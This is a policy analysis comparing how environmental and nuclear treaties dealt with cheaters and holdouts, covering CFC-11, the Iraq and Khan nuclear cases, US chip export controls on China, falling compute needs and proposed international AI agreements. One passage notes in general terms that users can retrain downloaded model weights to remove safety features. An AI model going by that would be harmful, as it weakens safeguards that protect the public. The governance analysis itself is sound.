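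*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements of the atmosphere to trace the emissions to their source. According to the scientists' own account in Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, annual emissions were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces.

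The share of the global increase that came from eastern China is much less certain than the location. The Protocol's scientific panel put the share at 60 per cent, plus or minus 40 (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*). Nobody has found where the rest came from. The report lists 20 stations in the global networks, and none is in India or on the mainland of Africa or South America. A factory in one of these places could have made CFC-11 without any nearby instrument recording its plume. In 2024 the Protocol's members approved $400,000 to assess sites for new stations.

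### The foam makers

Air measurements could point to a province but not to a company. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, looked for companies by posing as a customer and buying samples online. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reported evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11, and executives described its use as common practice. The group estimated that China emitted an average of 10,300 to 12,200 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017. This would account for most of the global increase and is towards the top of the range the air measurements allow for eastern China.

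*China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) explains why companies might have gone back to CFC-11, a gas they had given up. In 2012 China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings. The next year it began phasing out HCFC-141b, the legal foaming gas, and prices rose. CFC-11 was a cheap alternative, and few officials were looking for it. Inspectors often visit China's 50 or so authorised producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, but the country also has a great many small foam companies. Suppliers sold CFC-11 already blended into another ingredient, so inspectors had to test the mixture to find it. A refrigerator maker told the New York Times, "Nobody came to check what we were using", according to Cooling Post.

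At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegation called EIA's accusations baseless and objected to its undercover methods. It was more polite about the atmospheric scientists but suggested they warn the governments concerned before publishing. Between August and October, Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies. They found CFC-11 in the products of ten and discovered two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. At the November meeting, China admitted that its monitoring was "extremely weak". It then ran a second national campaign, gave inspectors portable detectors, offered rewards to informants and, in 2024, raised the penalties.

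Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) between 2018 and 2019, back to about the level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China were 10,000 tonnes a year (±3,000) lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017. These declines probably happened mostly because exposure led to effective enforcement. But 29.9 tonnes is tiny compared with thousands of tonnes a year, so the inspectors either missed the main factories or arrived after they had closed. A later EIA briefing also noted that China's enforcement data had not explained the scale of the emissions.

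There are also signs that CFC-11 production fell before anyone published findings about it. Factories that make CFC-11 often release two related gases, CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, eastern China's CFC-12 emissions dropped suddenly around 2016, and its carbon tetrachloride emissions around 2017. Some producers may have stopped for their own reasons, perhaps because the price of legal gases had changed.

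The members never formally blamed or punished China. This fits the theory of Chayes and Chayes, since a government that lacked the means to find the cheats improved its methods after others pointed them out. But China also had financial reasons to act. It receives more from the Multilateral Fund than any other country, and Japan warned at the July meeting that continued production in developing countries would make Japan's payments to the fund hard to justify.

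By 2019 the unreported production had added between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the air. The range is wide because nobody knows how fast old foam would have leaked without it. Chipperfield and colleagues expect this production to delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica, where WMO's *Executive Summary. Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) had projected recovery in about 2066. Some of the unreported CFC-11 is still inside foam and will escape later.

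### Leaks that break no rule

The same instruments have since revealed a larger problem that involves little or no cheating. The Protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making something else, such as plastics or newer refrigerants. In the 1990s its experts assumed that only 0.5 per cent of these feedstocks would leak and that their use would decline. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the typical leak is 3.6 per cent. Feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. If the leaks continue at this rate, the ozone layer outside the polar regions will recover in 2073, about seven years later than it would with leaks of 0.5 per cent. That delay is several times longer than the one from the illegal CFC-11.

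Air measurements can't distinguish an illegal factory from a leaky legal one, so scientists also need honest figures on what factories make and use. This makes the gap between measured and reported HFC-23 hard to interpret. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, which is still legal as a feedstock. Yang notes that other members suspected China when the excess appeared, partly because of its record with CFC-11 and partly because it is the largest producer.

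### Smugglers and licences

Air monitoring was little help against CFC smuggling in the 1990s, because CFCs made legally in Mexico would eventually leak into the same atmosphere whether or not someone smuggled them into Texas. The authorities therefore had to catch smugglers at the border or through their accounts.

*The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) reports that in some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics by value among smuggled goods. By one industry estimate, up to 20 per cent of the CFCs then in use may have come from the black market, though nobody could measure this trade well.

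Demand for smuggled CFCs came mostly from drivers. About 90 per cent of American cars had air conditioning, and converting an old unit to a new refrigerant cost between $200 and $800. Refilling it with CFCs was simpler, but the United States had taxed them since 1990 to encourage substitutes. The tax on the most damaging ones rose from $1.37 a pound to $5.35 by 1995, and by then many of these chemicals cost three times what they would have without it. A garage that bought smuggled gas could undercut its competitors and still make up to $2,000 on a canister.

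Smugglers could easily get CFCs because so much production was still legal. Developing countries could make them until 2010, companies in rich countries could make some for export to developing countries, and Russia had missed its deadline to stop. Anyone could also trade recycled CFCs, which are hard to tell from new ones, so some smugglers labelled new gas as recycled. Others declared that a shipment was passing through an American port to another country, then never sent it on. The tax and the grace period did much to make the treaty work, but they also created the black market.

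DeSombre expected the problem to fade as old cars went to the scrapyard. Large companies were already avoiding smuggled gas, which was often impure and could damage expensive equipment.

The members' main response was the licensing rule of 1997. If every export and import needs a licence, two governments can compare their records and notice a shipment that left one country and never reached the other. The rule has worked less well in practice. Illegal trade had reached an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of legal trade by 2005, according to EIA's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025). The treaty's secretariat recently reviewed 100 national licensing systems and found that only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports, 29 issued one for each shipment, and about a quarter covered goods in transit, which smugglers had exploited in the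 1990s. Members must report that they have a system, but no one checks whether it works.

Smugglers now trade in HFCs by much the same methods. In 2022 the European industry estimated that illegal gas might make up as much as 30 per cent of its market. The industry has reason to estimate high because it loses sales to smugglers, but a German regional government's 2019 survey of car repair shops found that about a quarter of one common HFC was illegal.

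### Iraq's secret programme beside inspected buildings

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. By the 1980s inspectors were visiting its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the fuel of its research reactors. They found nothing missing, even in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors did not enter. The enrichment work had begun in earnest after Israel bombed one of Iraq's reactors in 1981.

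The inspectors were following the rules. Safeguards at the time mainly covered declared material, and Iraq's secret work used undeclared material. Export controls also missed much of this work. One method used calutrons, huge electromagnets that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as wasteful. Their design was public, and Iraq could make many of the parts itself.

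Other governments discovered the programme only because Iraq lost a war. When the bombing started in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later identified more than 20. In April the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors far wider powers than the NPT did. American laboratories found traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of foreigners whom Iraq had held hostage at Tuwaitha, and a defector described the calutrons. In June inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away the calutrons' magnets while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the enrichment work in July.

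Iraq had made very little enriched uranium by then, and most estimates put it a few years from building a bomb with uranium it had enriched itself. But in 1995, after another defection, Iraq disclosed that in August 1990 it had started a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected reactor fuel and build a single bomb within months. The war interrupted the project. The six months between inspections could have been long enough to remove the material.

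### What swabs and the Additional Protocol added

The traces on the hostages' clothes showed how much a few specks of dust could reveal. The isotope uranium-235 makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, so a particle with a much higher share must have come from an enrichment plant. Particles are hard to clean away completely, and inspectors now collect them by wiping surfaces with cotton swabs, which they send to laboratories that can analyse single particles.

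The method worked in North Korea in 1992. The government had declared that it separated plutonium only once, in 1990. Plutonium decays at a known rate, so the laboratories could estimate when the plutonium on the swabs had been separated, and they found signs that this had happened on several occasions.

A swab is useful only if the inspector can get into the right building. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can add to its ordinary safeguards. A state that adds it has to describe much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit any building on a nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there. Under this rule, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have entered the buildings next to the ones they were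 checking. Inspectors may also ask to take samples away from nuclear sites.

More than 140 states have brought into force an Additional Protocol to their nuclear safeguards agreements. South Korea's first declaration under its protocol, in 2004, disclosed that some of its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier. The government said it had not known about the work. The ordinary safeguards rules probably would not have revealed it. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. It is also weaker against a hidden plant far from any declared site, because inspectors first need a reason to go there. That reason usually comes from a satellite image, an informant or a foreign intelligence agency.

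### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, Pakistan's leading centrifuge engineer, took his designs from a Dutch company where he worked in the 1970s. From about 1987 he and his partners sold the technology, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. Iraq received an offer in 1990 but suspected a trap.

Khan's business worked much like an ordinary manufacturer with foreign suppliers. A Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai managed orders, a factory in Malaysia machined parts, and firms or engineers in Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa supplied the rest. Most of these countries belonged to the NPT. Khan got around supplier controls by teaching factories in other countries to make the parts. Few suppliers made anything recognisable as part of a nuclear plant, false papers hid the buyers, and Malaysia was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

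Libya, an NPT member since 1975, ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges from Khan's network, which also supplied drawings for a bomb. American and British intelligence agencies recruited people inside the network and discovered the programme, which IAEA inspectors had not detected. In October 2003 the agencies had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed crates of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya had been negotiating with the two governments since March, and in December it announced it would give up its weapons programmes. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. He said he had acted without the Pakistani government's approval, which many analysts doubt, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

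The agencies had watched Khan's network for several years before they acted. Waiting helped them learn who belonged to it, but Libya received its bomb drawings in the meantime. In April 2004 the Security Council ordered every state to outlaw private trade of this kind, but few of Khan's partners spent long in prison.

### Comparing the delays

| Case | From start to exposure | What exposed it | Who responded | Harm done meanwhile |
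|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 2013 to 2018, about 5 years | Air measurements, then undercover purchases | China's government | 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes emitted by 2019; recovery delayed by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide |
| CFC smuggling | Early to mid-1990s, a few years at most | Customs seizures and tax investigations | Customs and tax authorities; treaty members, through licensing | Perhaps up to a fifth of the CFCs in use in the mid-1990s |
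| Iraq | About 1982 to 1991, 9 years | Defeat in war, a defector, uranium traces | UN Security Council and IAEA | No bomb, but possibly a few years from one |
| Khan network | About 1987 to 2003, 16 years | Informants and an intercepted ship | United States, Britain, Libya and Pakistan | Centrifuge technology in Iran, North Korea and Libya |

Scientists could detect the CFC-11 without anyone's permission because the gas spreads around the world. An enrichment plant releases very little material, and most of it settles nearby. It took a war and informants to expose the nuclear programmes, and no treaty can guarantee either. Similarly, inspectors found the main cache of Syria's undeclared chemicals only after the government had fallen.

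A five-year delay in discovering the extra CFC-11 emissions was tolerable because the harm built up gradually. The emissions came to about 13,000 tonnes a year, and the atmosphere already held around 5 million tonnes. Each year of delay added roughly the same amount of damage.

When a single actor could cause the harm, a secret programme has to be discovered early enough to stop it. If the programme needs six years to build a weapon, inspectors have to find it within that time. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it each year. The chance that they miss it for all six years is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. If the programme needs only two years, the chance is 64 per cent. If other governments need a year to respond, inspectors have to find the programme a year sooner, and the chance that they fail rises to 33 per cent for the six-year programme and 80 per cent for the two-year one. The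 same inspectors can therefore be adequate against a slow project and nearly useless against a fast one. The chance of stopping a secret AI project in time would depend heavily on how long its developer could hide the chips.

The damage from secret nuclear sales is also harder to undo. CFC-11 emissions dropped once most production had stopped, but nobody could take back the centrifuge designs that Khan sold to Iran and North Korea. Discovery doesn't guarantee an effective response, either, since North Korea still built a bomb after inspectors caught its false declaration.

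## Data on AI: whether a developer can be cut off

A defiant or secret AI project is much less dangerous if nobody will sell it the chips it needs. A few companies in the United States and friendly countries make nearly all of the best chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used this position to restrict China's supply, and these restrictions are the closest thing to a test of supplier controls on AI. Chinese developers have had fewer and slower chips than they wanted. Even so, in late 2026 their models trail the best American ones by less than a year, and the computing needed to reach any given level of ability keeps falling.

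### Who makes the chips

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the research group that produced the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, describes a supply chain with very few companies at each step. The last column of the table adds China's position as of 2025.

| Step | Who does it | What China has |
|---|---|---|
| Design | American companies, mostly Nvidia | Huawei and several smaller designers |
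| Fabrication | TSMC of Taiwan, in only a couple of plants | SMIC, whose chips are less advanced |
| Lithography (printing the circuits) | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | Older ASML machines and a prototype of its own |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, Micron of the United States | CXMT, which is a few years behind |

Lithography is probably the hardest step to copy. Extreme ultraviolet light has a very short wavelength, so it can draw very fine lines. Older machines must expose the same layer several times for a similar result, which costs more and ruins more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip.

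A developer needs all four steps, so governments that control any one of them can stop the supply of new chips. Nuclear exporters never had this much control, because Pakistan could buy centrifuge parts from ordinary engineering firms.

Stopping new sales doesn't remove the chips a country already has. The MIRI team expects an outsider's stock to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete, but this takes years. An obsolete chip can still train a model, but more slowly and with more electricity.

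If an outsider did obtain a large shipment of chips, it could put them to use quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, and that the fastest one planned at the gigawatt scale will take twelve.

### Four years of American controls

In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling China Nvidia's best AI chips or equipment for making advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of that equipment, added their own controls in 2023. The first American rules covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with each other. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on its leading chip, the H100, and sold the modified chip to China as the H800. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China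 in October 2023 and restricted high-bandwidth memory a year later.

The policy then loosened in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200. This chip was much better than anything China could then legally buy from Nvidia, though it was not the company's newest. The chips went through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

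Over the next six months the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. These figures come from records released by a House committee and described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Defense Department lists as alleged Chinese military companies.

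Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than the US approved. US records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $31,000 each, the 2025 price of an H100, that would be roughly 77,000 chips, or under a tenth of the number approved.

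So the government that designed the controls also had a financial interest in the sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. A supplier agreement on AI would hold only as long as the suppliers were willing to give up a large market.

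### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Smuggled chips are hard to count. The Washington think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Investigations can also be slow. In 2024, the Commerce Department began looking into whether Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, had diverted chips. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, and Democrats in Congress are asking whether officials mishandled the case.

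Chinese companies could also legally get around the controls by renting time on leading Nvidia chips in other countries when they could not buy them, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The United States closed this loophole on 19 November 2026, four years after the first controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. They also need one for most sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because American officials think buyers there might pass chips on.

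The new rule still lets Chinese companies rent some computing. EconoTimes puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, for one data centre or a group of linked ones. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, these would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the scale of some leading models, but only 38 days to perform 10²⁴.

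China's own chips make up part of the shortfall. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. According to CSIS, Huawei also used front companies to trick TSMC into making more than two million of the processors that go into Huawei's AI chips. TSMC made nearly all of the world's best AI chips, so it could have been the easiest place to enforce the controls, but it didn't know who the real customer was.

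### How much the controls slowed China

Chinese companies have behaved as if they were short of chips. They rented them abroad and bought them from smugglers, which they would have had little reason to do if domestic chips had been as good and as plentiful. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), a survey of large AI computing clusters, found about 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The survey covered only a small part of the world's AI computing, and American companies also spend more, so export controls don't explain the whole difference.

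The best evidence on the other side is that the gap between the two countries' models is small after four years of controls. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead, and EconoTimes mentions a November 2026 letter in which senators cited estimates of six to nine months.

Both critics and supporters of the export controls cite DeepSeek's R1 model. It came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI had previewed a comparable model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Critics take R1 as proof that clever engineers can manage with few chips. Supporters point out that DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules, and see R1 as evidence that those rules were badly drafted.

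The controls may have had an effect even with a gap of seven months, because China might have caught up without them. Chinese companies can also stay close behind American ones by learning from them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, since Chinese companies train their models on the output of American models and would have less to steal. If so, the gap partly measures how quickly Chinese companies can copy American ones.

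The gap may also be larger than public models suggest. In September 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on its own index of ability, while its best public model in November, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That adds a couple of months to the American lead, unless Chinese companies are holding back strong models too.

The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by months, not years. But a coalition could impose stricter controls, since the United States did not stop Chinese developers from renting chips until November 2026 and itself approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips. China is also the hardest country to cut off. A smaller holdout would have no equivalent of Huawei to design its chips or SMIC to make them, and if China joined the coalition, the holdout could not buy from those companies either.

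### The need for chips keeps shrinking

Developers find better training methods and data every year, so they need less computing to reach the same ability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) used scores from many different tests and estimated a fall of about sixfold a year.

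If the computation needed to train a model falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls a hundredfold in ln 100 ÷ ln *r* years. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and leave training below 10²² unmonitored. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years if the need falls threefold a year, and in about 2.6 years if it falls sixfold.

The next table shows what this could mean for a small group with 16 H100 chips, assuming they run at 40 per cent of their top speed. Together, the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

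| Years from now | Operations needed (threefold) | Time on 16 chips | Operations needed (sixfold) | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months | 1.7 × 10²³ | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10 weeks | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 8 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 3 weeks | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 34 hours |

The table probably overstates how fast small groups would catch up. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In its invented example, a method makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times more efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only a tenth more efficient. Sixteen chips also have too little memory to train the largest models easily. And a small group would first have to learn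 the new methods, which leading companies usually keep secret.

The same arithmetic helps explain why chip controls can work as intended and still leave only a small gap. Suppose controls limit a country to a fifth of its rival's computing power, but it learns all of the rival's methods. It can match the rival's current model once the computing power required has fallen fivefold, which takes about 18 months if the requirement falls threefold a year and 11 months if it falls sixfold. The controls would therefore put the country a year or so behind.

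In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's training record, which provides some evidence of how little computing a leading model takes (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations each to train. According to 机器之心, Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations.

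California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models their safety rules cover. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering that threshold to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Some readers concluded that agreements based on monitoring chips might already be too late. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) raised this worry about a proposal that relies on trailing developers having too little unmonitored computing to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of AI training, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest ones could well have taken more computing. He guessed that one of them took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Even if he is right, at the sixfold rate a training run of 10²⁴ operations could match that model in a little over three years.

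Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers use a lot of it on experiments that aren't counted in the total for a finished model. A chip shortage should therefore hurt a developer trying to discover new methods more than one repeating known methods. It could stop an outsider from taking the lead, but only delay the outsider in reaching a level of ability others already have.

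Governments could respond by lowering their limits as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel could do this whenever a model reaches a known level of ability with less computing than before. This would work for some years, but each reduction would bring more ordinary computers under the rules. Eventually inspectors would have to watch university laboratories and small companies as well as a few hundred large data centres.

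### Models that anyone can download

A developer that can't train a strong model may be able to download one. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Companies such as Anthropic normally keep this file on servers they control and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can cut off any customer. Others, including DeepSeek, publish the weights of their best models.

A company that has published a model's weights cannot take them back, because anyone can copy the file and run the model without any contact with the company. The company can delete the original and change the licence, but it doesn't know where all the copies are and cannot switch them off. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 are about 700 gigabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. In 2025 OpenAI published a smaller model that runs on a single H100 GPU. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safety features,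 for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

Model weights cannot be recalled once they are published or stolen, and neither could the centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan sold. Khan's customers still had to spend years building and running centrifuges, but someone who obtains a model's weights has the finished product. Chip controls can limit how many copies an outsider runs at once, since each needs computing power, but a few copies may be enough for some kinds of harm. An agreement could forbid new releases, but it would do little about any danger from models already published.

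### What a government can stop at home

A government has much more power over developers on its own territory. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). An executive order in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but officials found that existing law already let them block a model.

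The order could take effect because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, withdrawing the models would have achieved very little. The episode is weaker evidence that a government can stop AI development, since taking a model away from customers doesn't prevent the company from using it for research or from training a stronger one.

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone its next large training run shows how much that difference matters. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, while smaller research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the pause and found that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the model probably underestimates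 this effect slightly.

Limits on research might slow AI development more than limits on large training runs. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. If developers kept to this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the group's model predicts that it would add a median of about two weeks to the time before AI fully automates that research. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants governments to require by law, would add about two months. These forecasts come from one group's model and have wide ranges. A rule that restricts only large training runs leaves developers free to improve their methods, which reduces the need for such runs.

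Lifland thinks that making the risk from AI very small would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States probably cannot slow down for long enough without an agreement with other governments.

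## Arguments from analogy: how proposed AI agreements would treat outsiders

No international agreement limits how capable an AI system can be. Researchers have proposed several such agreements, taking most of their ideas for dealing with outsiders from older treaties, especially the nuclear one. The proposals differ mainly in which states must join first and what members would withhold from nonmembers.

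### A halt led by the United States and China

The strictest proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would stop everyone from developing superintelligence. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. Other states could join the treaty, but would need both countries' consent to sit on the Council.

Only members could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The NPT forbids the nuclear powers to help other states get nuclear weapons. The draft treaty would go further and require members to assist "reasonable measures" against a project in a non-member state, or at least not obstruct them. On paper, this would prevent a member great power from protecting a holdout the way China has protected North Korea.

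In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team wrote that members would ban imports of AI services from non-member countries, partly because developers there could spend less on safety and undercut everyone else. Members' citizens and companies could not fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. States that joined could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring.

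If an outsider kept working towards superintelligence, members would first impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware. States that left the treaty to race for superintelligence would face the same measures. They would also have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise their large chip clusters, so that no state could build up what it needed while a member and then leave, as North Korea did.

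The post offers North Korea and Iran as good examples of how governments can deal with a state that pursues forbidden technology. They are strange examples, because sanctions made North Korea poorer but it still has its bombs, and inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built by a non-member as dangerous as a large nuclear war, and by that standard the treatment of North Korea was a complete failure. They are more careful than the post about what precedents prove. In their view, an earlier treaty shows that governments can adopt a mechanism but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

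### Chips in exchange for inspections

The NPT promises its members nuclear technology if they accept inspections. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a similar bargain called the Secure Chips Agreement. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would certify each country's rules for frontier developers, and a country without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Suppliers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and list it in a register. Later steps would track chips from owner to owner, with random audits, and build in security features.

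This plan doesn't need the holdouts' consent because it builds on existing export controls. Chips also have far fewer suppliers than nuclear products do. According to Belfield, each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

But the plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing, and Belfield acknowledged that much better algorithms would weaken the case for it. In 2024 Belfield expected governments to raise their threshold of 10²⁶ operations over time, so that it covered only a few systems. Since then Anthropic has trained most of its models below that threshold and recommended lowering it. Belfield also expected the institutions to take years or decades to build. The nuclear regime took decades too, but the computing needed to reach a given level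 of AI capability is falling by two thirds every year, and the uranium needed for a bomb did not fall that fast.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) also proposes certifying whole countries instead of single companies. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The proposal is modeled on the bodies that set rules for aviation, shipping and banking, rather than on arms control. The United States, for example, limits flights by airlines from countries whose aviation regulators fall short of international standards. This gives foreign governments a reason to police their own airlines, which they can do more easily than American officials could.

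### How quickly members could leave

Finke is more pessimistic about membership and assumes that the NATO states and China limit the computing used for training while some states with a weaker but real capability stay out. If one of these outsiders buys enough chips to match the members' limit and begins building a data centre, members will want to be free to resume their own work before the data centre is finished. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends letting a member leave on four months' notice. That is close to the NPT's three months and shorter than most treaties require.

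The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. If an outsider took four months to build a data centre, a member that gave notice the day construction began would still be bound for eight months after it opened. But a four-month notice period would also help a member that wants to leave in order to race, because the others would have only four months to respond. After North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, the Security Council took more than three years to impose sanctions.

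Negotiators therefore have to decide whether they fear an outsider catching up more than a member leaving. They could avoid the choice if they could detect and stop an outsider's data centre, but Finke's calculation assumes they can't. Finke also suggests that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which international law sometimes accepts as grounds for leaving a treaty, so one determined holdout could bring down the whole agreement without breaking any rule.

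### Whether the leaders are enough

There is a good historical argument that agreement among the leading countries would be enough. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the NPT between themselves, and the treaty survived for 22 years without France and China, both nuclear powers, which joined only in 1992. The superpowers also agreed to abolish their intermediate-range missiles without involving any other nuclear power. A small group can negotiate faster and knows whom to watch. For AI the group could be very small, since Belfield thought that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. And if Chinese developers learn as much from American models as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues believe, slowing the leaders would also slow them.

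Scher and colleagues reply that a deal between the two powers would last only a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The comparison with France and China is also limited, because other governments knew how to deter those countries from using their arsenals, but nobody knows how to deter a superintelligence that its developer can't control.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Even the draft treaty starts with two governments, which would then bring in or suppress everyone else. A leaders' agreement that ignored outsiders would be temporary, but two extra years could be valuable if developers used them to work on safety.

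### Sabotage instead of a treaty

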